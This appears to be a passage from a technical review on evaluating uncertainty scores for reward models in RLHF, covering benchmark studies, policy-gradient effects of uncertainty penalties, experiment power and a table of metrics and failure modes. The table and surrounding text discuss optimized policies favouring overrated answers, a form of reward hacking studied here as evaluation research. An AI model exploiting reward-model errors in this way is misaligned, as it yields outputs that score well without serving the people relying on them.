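Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained language models with different reward models, collected human votes on the results and checked which of the benchmark's metrics predicted the votes. These were ordinary reward-model metrics, which mostly measured how well the scores ranked answers or models. The study therefore supports choosing a reward model by measured performance, but it doesn't show whether any uncertainty score is useful.

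Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy very slowly if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores. For a policy that chooses among a fixed list of answers, the gradient that adjusts the preference for answer y is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where π(y) is the probability of the answer and r̄ is the policy's average reward. If all the likely answers score close to r̄, the policy hardly changes. An uncertainty penalty can cause this. If λu happens to equal half the reward on every answer, the penalty halves every difference and every gradient, although the order of the answers stays the same. A developer should therefore check how much the penalized rewards vary between answers to the same prompt, using answers from the current policy.

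These results support both sides of a disagreement about whether to train a policy when testing uncertainty. *RewardUQ* did not train one, and there is a good case for this because the final policy also depends on the random seed, the learning rate, the pull towards the starting policy and the accuracy of the reward model. These factors add noise, so an experiment would need about 770 training runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.03 in average reward that Banerjee and colleagues found.

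An uncertainty score that does well in isolated tests can still be useless in optimization, because those tests leave out selection, scale and changes in the answers. This is the case for judging a score by the trained policy. Best-of-n is a compromise in which the tester scores one pool of answers with several uncertainty penalties and labels only the answers each penalty ranks highest. All the penalties are applied to the same answers and the same reward model, and there is no training to add noise. Reinforcement learning can then be the final check for the few scores that pass.

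So far, the evidence links uncertainty metrics to policy quality only loosely. In the routing study, a better order accompanied a gain of about one point on Arena-Hard, which is within the noise. Banerjee and colleagues found fewer bad runs but no reliable change in average quality. None of the policy-training experiments described here kept the reward model fixed and trained policies with several uncertainty scores that differed in AUROC, calibration error and rank correlation. Without such an experiment, a higher AUROC is a reason to try an uncertainty score in training, but it doesn't predict how much the policy will improve.

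| Use | Primary metric | Check | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to a stronger judge | Error rate of the combined system at the planned coverage | Margin and random routing; the stronger judge's errors on routed pairs | Confident errors never reach the stronger judge |
| Filtering training pairs | Selective risk at the planned coverage | Share of each type of prompt that remains | The filter removes hard but useful pairs |
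| Penalty in best-of-n | Share of winners overrated by more than λu; uncertainty on the best answers | Repeat at rising n; compare with λ = 0 and shuffled uncertainty | Rare overrated answers with low uncertainty |
| Penalty in reinforcement learning | Signed gap in the highest-scoring tenth of answers | Compare policies at equal KL divergence, over several seeds | Errors that all ensemble members share; a wrong scale |
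| Active learning | Fall in error rate per new label | Same number of random labels | The score selects pairs on which raters truly disagree |
| Deciding when to stop training | Trend in gold reward on fresh answers | A second gold source with different errors | The gold model overrates the same answers |
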